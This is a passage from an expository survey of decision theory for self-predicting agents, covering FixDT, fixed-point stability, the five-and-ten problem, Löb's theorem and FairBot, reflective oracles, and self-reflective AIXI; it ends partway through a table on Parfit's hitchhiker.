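The first condition stops an agent from believing whatever would be useful. In *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, Marxen adapts another of Greaves's cases, in which Emily sees a child in front of her. Five more children in a nearby house can read her mind. If she gives probability 0 to the first child being there, all five will come out to play. Otherwise, each will toss a coin to decide. If Emily believes what she sees, her average penalty across the six beliefs is about 0.21, because she can only give each of the five children a probability of 1/2. If she denies it, her average penalty is about 0.17. Any theory on which people should adopt whichever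 beliefs would then be most accurate therefore implies that she should deny it. FixDT does not, because the child is there whatever Emily believes, so a probability of 0 is not a fixed point.

Marxen's own example is closer to Leap. Sony has to take a course that will go well if he does some unpleasant preparation. He will prepare unless he becomes highly confident that the course will go badly, and given his history, he has an even chance of avoiding such pessimism. Marxen thinks that Sony should assign a probability of 0.5 to doing badly, but certainty of doing badly would be more accurate because it would make itself true. Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein reply to cases like Emily's that beliefs should fit the world rather than change it, so an agent should ignore what adopting a belief would cause. Marxen objects that this is hard to combine with the view that rational belief aims at accuracy.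 By analogy, a trader who wants valuable cars should take into account that a new car loses value once somebody buys it.

However, Sony's probability of 0.5 may not be stable. If he kept to it, he would not be highly confident of doing badly, so he would do the preparation and the course would probably go well. A probability of 0.5 makes sense only while he doesn't know whether his confidence will rise or fall. Under FixDT, he should expect to do well, since that belief also makes itself true.

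### Actions as predictions

Demski extends the theory to ordinary actions. Suppose a robot's motor turns on or off according to the probability the robot assigns to the motor turning on. If the robot is certain that the motor will turn on, the motor turns on. The robot chooses what to do by choosing what to expect, and needs no separate list of available actions.

*Agents as webs of beliefs*, a blog post from June 2026, applies this to people. According to the post, the belief "I will move my arm" causes the nervous system to move the arm. This could explain procrastination, because to act, people who know which act is best must also expect to do it, and their old habits may lead them to expect otherwise.

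The theory gives no answer if b has no fixed point. Let X be the sentence "my probability of this sentence is below 1/2". If the agent gives X a probability below 1/2, X is true and its probability should be 1. If the agent gives X a probability of 1/2 or more, X is false and its probability should be 0. So no probability is stable, just as no prediction is right about a device that always does the opposite of what is predicted.

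Demski therefore requires b to be continuous, which guarantees a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. For example, b might fall in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the agent's probability for X rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The agent would then settle on exactly 0.5. Demski defends this as a limit on how precisely the agent knows its own probabilities. But if the agent's probability is exactly 0.5, X is false, and an observer who could read the exact figure would know that. So a fixed point of b is stable from the agent's point of view but may not fit the facts.

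### Attracting and repelling fixed points

Suppose that when the robot gives a probability p to its motor turning on, the motor turns on with probability

b(p) = 3p² − 2p³

Setting b(p) = p and factoring gives p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1.

| Robot's probability that the motor turns on | How often the motor turns on |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 40% | 35.2% |
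| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% |
| 90% | 97.2% |
| 100% | 100% |

If the robot starts at 60 per cent and keeps replacing its probability with the frequency that results, it moves to 64.8, 71.6, 80.3, 89.9 and 97.2 per cent, approaching 100. If it starts at 40, it approaches 0. The middle fixed point repels nearby probabilities and the two ends attract them, because the slope of b, 6p(1 − p), is 1.5 at the middle and 0 at the ends. Each step therefore makes a small deviation from the middle about 1.5 times as large, and almost eliminates a small deviation from either end.

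This makes no difference to a robot that already knows b. If having the motor on is worth 10 and having it off is worth 0, the three fixed points are worth 0, 5 and 10, and FixDT selects certainty that the motor will turn on. Demski's objection concerns a robot that has to learn b from experience.

Such a robot sees whether the motor turned on, but never sees the probability. Demski supposes that its b is a weighted average of several hypotheses, each also a function from distributions to distributions. A hypothesis gains weight if it was pulling the robot's probability towards what then happened. At 90 per cent, the motor turns on more often than the robot expects, so hypotheses that pull upwards gain weight on average and the robot moves towards 100. At 51 per cent, the motor turns on about 51.5 per cent of the time, so hypotheses that pull the robot back to 50 lose weight. Demski concludes,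 without proof, that an agent can probably learn the attracting fixed points but not the repelling ones.

With this motor the robot loses nothing, because the best fixed point attracts. But b(p) = 1/2 + (2p − 1)³/2 has the same three fixed points with their stability reversed. A robot that was 99 per cent sure the motor would turn on would find it turning on 97.1 per cent of the time. If it adopted that figure as its new belief, the frequency would fall to 91.7 per cent, and further corrections would take it down towards 50 per cent, so the robot could not learn to turn the motor on reliably.

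Even an attracting fixed point can stay hidden. Suppose that the original formula is true, but the robot also considers a false hypothesis, p/2, on which the motor turns on half as often as the robot expects. If the two hypotheses have equal weight, then

b(p) = (3p² − 2p³)/2 + p/4

The only fixed point is now 0. The robot expects the motor to stay off, and it does. Both hypotheses predicted this, so neither loses weight, and the robot never discovers that it could have turned the motor on. With this motor, 0 is the only fixed point whenever the false hypothesis carries more than a fifth of the weight. If it carried only a tenth, the robot could settle on a belief of about 94 per cent that the motor will turn on, and the motor would turn on about 99 per cent of the time. The false hypothesis would have predicted 47 per cent, so it would soon lose its influence.

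One reader answered that agents never learn about things they don't try, and that the robot could explore. Demski replied that exploring only among fixed points can't confirm one that the robot doesn't already believe in. The robot could find it by occasionally holding a belief it expects to be wrong, but that would break the first condition of FixDT.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the theory of AI, saw nothing wrong with being limited to attracting fixed points. Kosoy sketched an agent that watches two switches. It controls one and the other behaves like a fair coin, but it doesn't know which is which. If it gives a probability x to the switch it controls being up, that switch is up with probability

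f(x) = 1/2 + ∛(2x − 1)/2

At first each switch has a 50 per cent chance of being the controllable one. The agent can consistently expect each switch to be up with a probability of about 68 per cent. The one it controls is then up about 85 per cent of the time and the other about half the time, so the agent gathers evidence about which switch it controls. As the evidence accumulates, the fixed points for the controllable switch move towards 0 and 1. If the ends of f had repelled instead, the agent would have started with only one fixed point, at 50 per cent for each switch, and so would have had no choice of beliefs.

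Kosoy's sketch shows how an agent might learn what it controls if its initial hypotheses leave it some useful fixed points. The sketch does not help the robot whose false hypothesis removed every fixed point except 0.

*Agents as webs of beliefs* objects that an agent following FixDT has to find every consistent set of beliefs before it can do anything. The post instead proposes small "drives" that push up the probabilities of things the agent wants. Suppose you have a 36 per cent chance of winning a race if you train and a 4 per cent chance if you don't. A gentle upward push on your probability of winning can't change those figures much, because the evidence constrains them. But it can raise your probability of training, because whatever probability you assign to training makes itself true. You may end up almost certain to train, with a 36 per cent chance of winning. The post acknowledges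 that such an agent could get stuck in a poor equilibrium, since it has no way of jumping to a better one.

### Death in Damascus

In an older theory, the agent reaches a fixed point by deliberating until its probabilities stop changing. The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed the idea in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, and the standard example is Gibbard and Harper's version of the Samarra story. Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow", and the man flees to Aleppo, where Death is waiting. Death follows an appointment book, drawn up weeks earlier using highly reliable predictions of where people will be.

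Suppose the man knows about the book and is certain it is right. Let q be his probability that he will go to Aleppo, which is also his probability that Death will be there. Causal decision theory holds Death's location fixed, so the man's chance of surviving is 1 − q in Aleppo and q in Damascus. The more likely he thinks he is to go to either city, the better the other one looks. The two are equally good only when q = 1/2.

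Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, explains how deliberation can lead the man there. At each moment he shifts some probability towards the act that looks better, then re-evaluates both. A simple rule of this kind replaces q with q + k(1 − 2q), where k measures how strongly he reacts.

| Strength of reaction, k | Successive probabilities of going to Aleppo |
|---|---|
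| 0.25 | 90%, 70%, 60%, 55%, and so on towards 50% |
| 0.75 | 90%, 30%, 60%, 45%, and so on towards 50% |
| 1 | 90%, 10%, 90%, 10%, without end |

Armendt notes that continuous adjustment is guaranteed to reach the equilibrium, whereas adjustment in separate steps may oscillate unless the reactions weaken over time.

The agent should deliberate this long because a choice should rest on everything the agent believes when making it, including beliefs that came from the deliberation. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) offers the related principle that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. If the man simply resolved to go to Aleppo, he would immediately wish he were staying. Arntzenius's theory needs continuity to guarantee an equilibrium, so it does not cover a perfect predictor who pays people only if at least one of their final probabilities for their acts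 is strictly between 0 and 1. Arntzenius argues that no such predictor could exist in a world like ours, because a physical system that changes continuously could not react in jumps.

It is less clear what the man should do once he reaches 50 per cent. *Dynamic deliberation*, a discussion of Skyrms's work, explains that an equilibrium can be a decision to do one thing or a state of indecision. According to Armendt, the man is then free to pick either city, as people do between equally good options. Schwarz is unsure what the man should do, and suggests that his indecision might be no more than giving each city equal probability, with no special mechanism to resolve it. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that for many similar problems, treating the equilibrium as a "mixed" decision relies on miscalculating expected utility.

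*Dicing with death* considers a version in which the man can pay to let a coin toss decide. According to the post, the only equilibrium under causal decision theory is to be undecided between the cities and certain not to toss the coin. While undecided, the man expects an even chance of survival in either city, so he sees no reason to pay for the toss. But if Death can foresee how he will break the tie and can't foresee the toss, people who refuse to pay nearly always die, while half of those who pay survive. One-boxers object to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem on the same grounds, though only money is at stake there.

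Deliberation and FixDT can lead to different choices. In Leap, deliberation gives Bob no reason to move from whatever confidence he starts with, while under FixDT he should become certain of success. Armendt notes that in Newcomb's problem, deliberation under causal decision theory can lead straight to taking both boxes, because growing confidence in two-boxing never makes one-boxing look better. FixDT recommends two-boxing if b(p) describes only what believing p would cause, and one-boxing if b also treats the belief as evidence about the box. Demski leaves open whether b must be causal, so FixDT does not settle the dispute over how many boxes to take.

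### Learning from rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved what certain learning programs can settle on when their rewards depend on their policy as well as their acts. For example, other drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car more often if they know that it always gives way. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different acts and learns from the rewards. The programs they studied are "value-based", meaning that they estimate the reward from each act and increasingly take the act with the highest estimate.

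The theorem uses the concept of ratifiability, which Richard Jeffrey introduced into the theory of individual choice (Skyrms, *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, 1990). In Bell and colleagues' version, a policy is ratifiable if every act it sometimes selects is a best act for an agent with that policy. Going to Aleppo for certain is not ratifiable, because staying in Damascus would then be better.

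Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner converges to a policy, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy must be ratifiable. Otherwise some other act would bring a higher reward, and a learner that kept trying every act would eventually discover this and change its behaviour.

Their version of Newcomb's problem shows the cost. Let x be the probability that the learner takes one box. A predictor knows x and fills the opaque box with that probability. With smaller prizes than usual, the expected rewards are

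One box: 10x

Both boxes: 10x + 5

Whole policy: x × 10x + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But at every value of x, the learner finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more. The only ratifiable policy is therefore to always take both, which earns 5, so the learner cannot converge to the best policy. Always taking one box can still be a fixed point in FixDT's sense, since an agent that expects to take one box can do so and find the box full.

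The theorem applies to learners that never stop exploring. Without endless exploration, the limit only has to satisfy a weaker condition, that all the acts the policy takes do equally well. Always one-boxing meets this condition trivially, because it involves only one act. A learner that stopped trying two-boxing before it learned of the extra 5 could keep one-boxing and earn more.

Some environments have several ratifiable policies. In one coordination game, a learner plays against an opponent who uses the same policy. Each earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If the policy chooses A with probability x, choosing A earns 2x on average and choosing B earns 1 − x. The ratifiable policies are always A, always B, and A with probability 1/3. The last is unstable because the learner earns more from A when x is above 1/3 and more from B when x is below it. A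 learner that starts below 1/3 will tend towards always choosing B, although always choosing A would earn twice as much.

Bell and colleagues also prove that every environment with continuous responses has at least one ratifiable policy, but that a learner may be unable to reach it. In what they call the Repellor Problem, the only ratifiable policy chooses among three acts with equal probability. They prove that a common type of learner, which favours better-looking acts and gradually experiments less, almost surely never settles on any policy in this problem. When it gets close to equal probabilities, its experience tends to push it away. But in simulations of a slightly uneven version of Death in Damascus, where the only ratifiable policy is also the best, this type of learner reliably reached that policy if it reduced its experimenting slowly enough.

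These failures occur because the learner evaluates acts while treating its current policy as fixed. If it compared the rewards of whole policies in Newcomb's problem, it could discover that 5 + 5x is highest when x = 1. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that compares policies by how well they would do under the least favourable hypothesis it considers possible. This learner chooses the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. However, Aryal and colleagues give it a model of the type of environment it is in, while Demski's robot would have to find out for itself which of its beliefs affect the world.

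## Whether an agent can predict its own future actions

Demski's robot had to learn from experience how its beliefs moved its motor. A computer program that can read its own code could instead work out what it will do by reasoning about the code, and so know its action before choosing it.

A program that knows what it will do has trouble choosing by comparing acts. Under EDT, the value of an act A depends on P(S | A), which equals P(S and A) / P(A). If the program is certain that it won't do A, this is 0/0, which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the problem is hard to avoid in standard probability theory, which gives probability 1 to every logical truth. A deterministic program's output follows logically from its code, so a program that knew its own code would have to be certain of its act.

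Imagining a different act doesn't obviously help either. A commenter on *On decision-prediction fixed points* says that someone who knows exactly what a chess program will play can still ask what would happen if it played something else. The post's author replies that for a reasoner who knew every logical consequence of the code, this supposition would be a contradiction, from which anything follows. The commenter is right about people, who can ignore the code and look at the board, but it is harder to say how a program should ignore its own code.

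### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent and its world as two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The world pays the agent whatever it takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

"If the agent takes $5, it gets x, and if it takes $10, it gets y."

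If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. An agent that follows this rule and searches for long enough will always take the $5.

The reason is a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so Peano Arithmetic can express claims about what programs do and about what it can itself prove. Let □P stand for "P is provable in the system". Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, state the theorem as follows:

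If the system proves □P → P, then the system proves P.

Löb's theorem implies that a system can prove "if P is provable, then P" only for sentences P that it can already prove.

In the five-and-ten problem, let P be "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent's search then finds a proof in which $5 is the better choice, so the agent takes the $5.
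2. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. P is therefore true if it is provable. The system can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, and P is true. The mistake is that the agent is designed to treat "if it takes $10, it gets $0" as information about what the $10 bill is worth, when the sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take the bill. A longer search doesn't help, since it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

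The design also favours the $5 because the agent takes it when it finds a proof. An agent that searched short proofs first and acted on the first one it found would take the $10, because the honest proof is very short. But this result is fragile, because in a more complicated world the honest proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length.

Adding uncertainty does not reliably solve the problem. If an agent allows for the possibility that its hardware could fail, every act can have a positive probability, but its estimate of how an unusual act would turn out is then based on cases of hardware failure. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a machine that would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly, since a damaged machine does many things badly, so it always turns left, even if the right-hand path is better.

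Occasional random acts work better, as long as the agent can't foresee them, because the agent then sees what happens when it takes the $10 bill. However, a random act can have different results from a settled habit. For example, an employer who could read the code of applicants for a security guard job might not foresee a random theft, but would reject an applicant whose code made stealing a normal choice.

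A better proof search also solves the problem. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017) describes an agent that collects every provable sentence of the form "if the agent does this, the outcome is that" and then takes the act paired with the best outcome. The world's code makes it provable that taking $10 yields $10, so the agent would take the $5 only if it had also found a proof that taking $5 yields at least $10. That proof's conclusion would be false, because the agent would receive only $5. If the system proves only truths, the agent therefore takes the $10.

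This agent can still find spurious proofs, as Benya Fallenstein pointed out in a comment, but they do no harm. Suppose it breaks ties in favour of the $10. The system can then prove that the agent takes the $10, and so also that "if it takes $5, it gets $10". The two acts tie, and the agent takes the $10. If it instead breaks ties in favour of the $5, a proof that it takes the $10 would lead to the same tie and make it take the $5. The agent still takes the $10 under this rule, but the system cannot prove in advance that it will.

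### Acts that depend on what is provable

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that does whatever the predictor foresees has two fixed points, and an agent that does the opposite has none. This changes if the agent responds to what is provable instead of to a forecast.

Let a be the sentence "the agent takes one box". An agent's rule has the form a ↔ φ(a), where φ is a formula that may mention a. Some rules, such as a ↔ not-a, have no solution. Barasz and colleagues use a theorem of provability logic, in which □ means "it is provable that". The theorem guarantees that a rule has a solution if every a in φ lies inside a □. The solution is unique in the sense that any two solutions are provably equivalent.

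The table applies this theorem to four rules, assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

| The agent takes one box exactly when | Rule | Solution for a | What it takes | Is that provable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is provable that it takes one | a ↔ □a | A true sentence | One box | Yes |
| It is not provable that it takes both | a ↔ not-□(not-a) | A false sentence | Both boxes | Yes |
| It is not provable that it takes one | a ↔ not-□a | "Arithmetic is consistent" | One box | No |
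| It is provable that it takes both | a ↔ □(not-a) | "Arithmetic is inconsistent" | Both boxes | No |

The first two agents do whatever is provable about them, so Löb's theorem determines their actions. The first agent's rule gives □a → a, so a is provable. The second agent's rule gives □(not-a) → not-a, so not-a is provable.

Like the counterpredictive device, the last two agents do the opposite of anything provable about them. The system proves nothing about what they will do, so there is no contradiction. To predict either agent, the system would have to prove its own consistency, which a consistent system of this kind can't do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Someone who assumes that arithmetic is consistent can predict both agents, but only from outside the system.

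Agents can also use proofs to predict one another. In Barasz and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player is a program that can read the other's code. If each tried to simulate the other, neither would finish. Their program FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Suppose two FairBots play each other, and let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

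1. By the definition of FairBot, □A → B and □B → A.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both are true.
3. The system therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, it proves "A and B", and both programs cooperate.

The programs cooperate because each needs a proof that the other cooperates, although mutual defection might have seemed just as consistent. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. It holds even if the two programs are written in different programming languages, and a FairBot with a limited proof search still works if the limit is high enough. No opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates, provided that arithmetic proves only truths.

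This foresight has limits. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of increasingly cautious opponents, and any agent of FairBot's general type that defects against unconditional defectors will fail to reach cooperation with those far enough along it.

### A predictor that searches for proofs

Barasz and colleagues regard their game as analogous to Newcomb's problem, and cousin_it's method makes it possible to work through a small version. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box exactly when it can prove that the agent will take only that box, so "the box is full" means □a. Suppose also that the agent ignores the $1,000 and only wants the opaque box to be full. It takes one box exactly when it can prove that doing so implies a full box:

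a ↔ □(a → □a)

Each a on the right is inside a □, so the agent's act is well defined.

1. Suppose a is provable. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so the system can also prove □a, and therefore a → □a.
2. This is the proof that the agent needs, so it takes one box.
3. The system can reproduce steps 1 and 2, so it proves □a → a.
4. By Löb's theorem, a is provable. The predictor finds the proof and fills the box, and the agent takes it and gets $1,000,000.

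The agent and the predictor both foresee the choice with certainty, and the agent still has a reason for it.

The result is different if the agent also wants the $1,000. Suppose it ranks all four possible payoffs and takes the act with the best provable outcome. If one-boxing were provable, the system could also prove "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets $1,001,000", because the agent would provably not take both. This is the best payoff, so the agent would take both boxes and the system would have proved something false. One-boxing is therefore not provable, so the predictor leaves the box empty and the agent gets at most $1,000.

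cousin_it expects the method to succeed when every act provably leads to some outcome. That condition fails here, because no proof establishes what the agent would get by taking both boxes. In the five-and-ten problem, the payoff didn't depend on what anyone could prove, so spurious proofs were harmless. Here the predictor acts on proofs about the agent, and the possibility of a spurious proof costs the agent $1,000,000.

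### Reflective oracles

A predictor that relies on proofs has nothing to report about some agents. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe a hypothetical device that always gives an answer, but sometimes at random. Its questions have the form "Is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?" M may toss coins and may also consult the oracle, even about itself. For programs that are certain to finish and return 0 or 1, a reflective oracle follows three rules:

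- If the probability is greater than p, it answers "yes".
- If the probability is less than p, it answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way, with any probabilities.

Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program's probability of returning 1 is greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability x, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

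| Probability of answering "yes" (x) | Probability that the program returns 1 | Answer the rules require | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | "No" | No |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | "No" | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | "Yes" | No |
| 0 | 1 | "Yes" | No |

The only consistent oracle answers this question "yes" or "no" at random, each with probability 1/2. If the program asked about 0.3 instead of 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "yes" with probability 0.7, and the program would return 1 with probability 0.3.

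Fallenstein and colleagues could not use Brouwer's theorem to show that one oracle can do this for every program at once, because the required answer jumps from "no" to "yes" as the probability passes p. They used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to rules that give a set of permitted values instead of a single value. If each set is non-empty and convex, and the graph of the rule includes its own boundary, some point belongs to the set that the rule assigns to it. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer "yes" with any probability between 0 and 1. These permitted values fill the gap in the graph with a vertical line, so the graph must meet the diagonal. The proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem because there are infinitely many programs and values of p.

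The proof does not construct an oracle, and no ordinary computer could act as one. But some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to the oracle's probabilities, though nobody can tell at any given stage how close the estimates are. Jan Leike and others showed this in 2016, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) builds on their result. Other reflective oracles are not even limit-computable.

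An agent with a reflective oracle can solve the five-and-ten problem. Let the $10 be worth 1 and the $5 be worth 0.5, and let E be a program that returns 1 with probability

(value of taking $10 − value of taking $5 + 1) / 2 = (1 − 0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

The agent asks the oracle whether E returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes the $10 if the answer is "yes". The probability is 0.75, so it takes the $10. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this method always selects an act that is best according to CDT, even if calculating the values requires consulting the oracle about other agents of the same kind.

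This agent has no trouble with self-knowledge because it never tries to predict its own action. But someone has to give it a description of the world that leaves its action as a variable, and Demski and Garrabrant regard isolating that variable as most of the work. An agent that has to find itself in a description of the whole world still has the problem with self-knowledge.

### Correct probabilities and several oracles

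A reflective oracle gives correct probabilities, but these may not be enough to predict what will happen. The contrary program returns 1 exactly half the time, and a predictor that knows this can still only guess the result of any particular run. Consulting the oracle again doesn't help, because its random answers are independent of one another. Newcomb's predictor would do no better against an agent that chose this way than against one that tossed a coin.

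The same thing happens when agents try to outguess each other. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both were deterministic and could predict each other, whichever was going to lose would switch. Players that use a reflective oracle instead choose heads half the time, because the oracle answers their questions at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these players play a Nash equilibrium in every game.

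They also prove the converse. For every Nash equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are rational numbers, some reflective oracle leads the players to play that equilibrium. In the coordination game from the previous section, where matching on A pays more than matching on B, both players choose A with one reflective oracle and B with another, even though the players' code doesn't change.

Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. It would be consistent for the program to return 1 always, never or half the time. The code does not determine which, so a predictor that knew all the code but not which oracle was in use could not predict the program. The agent does not choose the oracle either, whereas under FixDT an agent selects the fixed point that is best for it.

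With reflective oracles, every question about a program has an answer, but the answer may depend on which oracle is used. In provability logic, by contrast, the solution was unique, but the system sometimes couldn't prove what the agent would do.

### Predicting a whole history

The agents discussed so far each make one choice, but an agent that acts for a long time might want to predict its entire future, including its own later actions. Work on this problem starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and plans the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

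Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes trying to solve this by having the agent predict the whole sequence of its actions and observations, not just the observations. The attempt failed because AIXI's actions are too complex for any of the programs it considers, so nothing guarantees that it will learn to predict them. A reflective oracle removes this obstacle because the agent can then consider every program that consults the oracle, and the agent is itself such a program.

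Wyeth calls the resulting agent self-reflective AIXI. It has one probability distribution over complete histories. Let h be the history so far, a a possible next act, rᵢ the reward at step i, and γᵢ the weight given to that reward. The agent chooses the act with the highest value of

Q(a, h) = E[ Σ γᵢ rᵢ | h, a ]

where the sum runs over all steps from now on. It plans only the next act and predicts its later ones. The formula never involves dividing by zero, because the distribution gives every finite history a positive probability. Wyeth leaves open what happens when the agent becomes almost certain of its act and the probabilities of the others get very close to zero.

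Predicting its own later actions is useful to an agent that may lose control of itself. For example, a robot might be cleaning up a nuclear accident in a room where radiation sometimes corrupts its decisions. AIXI would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly, because it assumes that it will carry out its plans. Self-reflective AIXI can learn from its past actions that it behaves badly in that room, and stay out.

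An agent that predicts its own actions can be wrong about them and never find out. In an example that Wyeth credits to a user called Diffractor, an agent on an island wants to reach another island and swims well, but after jumping in it could also choose to sink. Staying is worth 0.6, arriving 1 and drowning 0, so the agent will jump only if it assigns a probability above 0.6 to swimming. If it starts with a probability of 0.5, it stays and never learns that it would have swum. AIXI would plan to jump and swim, and would do both.

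In a post, Wyeth proposed a theorem that an agent with nearly correct beliefs about its own behaviour would act nearly optimally. According to a later note in the post, the proof is broken and the theorem is probably false as stated. An earlier agent, Self-AIXI, also predicts its own actions, but keeps separate beliefs about its behaviour and its environment. Its inventors assumed that its actual behaviour was among the possibilities it considered, but gave no case where this was true. Wyeth and colleagues proved that such cases exist if the agent uses a reflective oracle.

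### Embedded universal predictive intelligence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a fuller theory of agents that predict themselves. These agents have beliefs about "universes", each of which specifies how the agent behaves and how everything else responds. An agent's own action is therefore evidence about which universe it is in. The agents choose as EDT recommends. An agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself therefore cooperates, because its cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

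The main theorem on prediction says that the agent's probabilities for the entire future, including its own acts, converge to the true ones with probability 1. It depends on two assumptions:

- A grain of truth. Let ρ be the agent's distribution over histories and υ the true one. There must be a constant C greater than 0 such that ρ(h) is at least C × υ(h) for every history h. This holds if the agent gives the true universe any positive probability at the start.
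- A grain of uncertainty. The agent must give every finite history a positive probability, so that it can evaluate acts that it doesn't expect to perform. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough.

The first assumption is hard to satisfy because the true universe contains the agent. Adding the agent's behaviour to the list of possibilities changes its beliefs, which may change its behaviour, and so on. The list must therefore be a fixed point that already includes the agents that reason with it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the programs with access to a reflective oracle form such a list. This list contains every computable universe and every universe that combines their agents with an environment that can run on the same oracle.

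The agent's total prediction loss is also bounded. If the shortest description of the true universe is 100 bits long, the loss never exceeds 100 bits, however long the agent lives. The agent may therefore predict itself badly at first, but it can't keep doing so indefinitely.

Meulemans and colleagues introduce a second device, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the agent's own overall predictions instead of about individual programs. They prove that it also exists, and it has different advantages from the first device.

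| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that may run forever without answering | The oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible answers arbitrarily | The missing probability has no effect on the prediction |
| Starting beliefs | Agents may have different ones | All agents share the same ones |
| Planning | Can extend over an infinite future | Must be approximate, looking a limited number of steps ahead |
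| Uniqueness | Several oracles are consistent | Unknown |

Accurate self-prediction does not guarantee good choices. Some of these agents look only a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on their self-predictions after that. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for some ways of measuring a program's simplicity, there is a computable environment in which such an agent never comes to act optimally, even judged by its own beliefs about the environment. This can happen even when the grain-of-truth assumption holds. The proof builds on earlier work about "dogmatic" beliefs, which an agent never tests because testing them seems too dangerous.

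The agent on the island shows how this is possible. It correctly predicts that it will stay there, and further experience of staying will confirm the prediction. The convergence theorem covers only the history that actually unfolds, which doesn't include swimming. The grain of uncertainty gives swimming a defined value but doesn't make that value accurate, which was also Demski and Garrabrant's objection to relying on hardware failures. Agents that look further ahead over time avoid the problem because they rely less and less on predictions of what they would do later.

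When several agents interact, the theorems also require them all to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues prove, for example, that players who don't know what game they are in can learn to play almost as well as possible against one another, with a probability that approaches 1. But they find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify. They speculate that it might fit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is more reasonable for an agent predicting itself, which can use one oracle for both itself and its environment. The environment doesn't need to consult the oracle, but it must be among the possibilities the agent considers.

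## Whether a predictor can be right about situations that never arise

The agent on the island never found out how it would behave in the water, because its own forecast kept it on land. A forecast of somebody else's behaviour can also prevent the situation it is about. In a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if he expects her to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. Nothing can force her to pay once she arrives. If the driver expects her to refuse, she stays in the desert and never makes the choice he was predicting.

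In counterfactual mugging, a coin toss determines whether the predicted situation arises. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks you for $10 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $100, but only if it predicted that you would have paid after tails. Omega doesn't ask you for anything after heads, so the prediction that determined whether you got the $100 is never tested.

### What the prediction has to be right about

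In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver's forecast is "if she reaches the city, she will refuse to pay". If this counted as true whenever its first half was false, as such statements do in the five-and-ten problem, a driver who left everyone in the desert would never be wrong. To be accurate, the driver has to be right about what those hitchhikers would have done in the city.

The driver's record can't establish this. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 hitchhikers would pay and 500 would refuse.

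| | Accurate driver | Suspicious driver |
|---|---|---|
| Payers taken to the city | 495 | 99 |
| Refusers taken to the city | 5 | 1 |
| Share of passengers who pay | 99 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Payers left in the desert | 5 | 401 |

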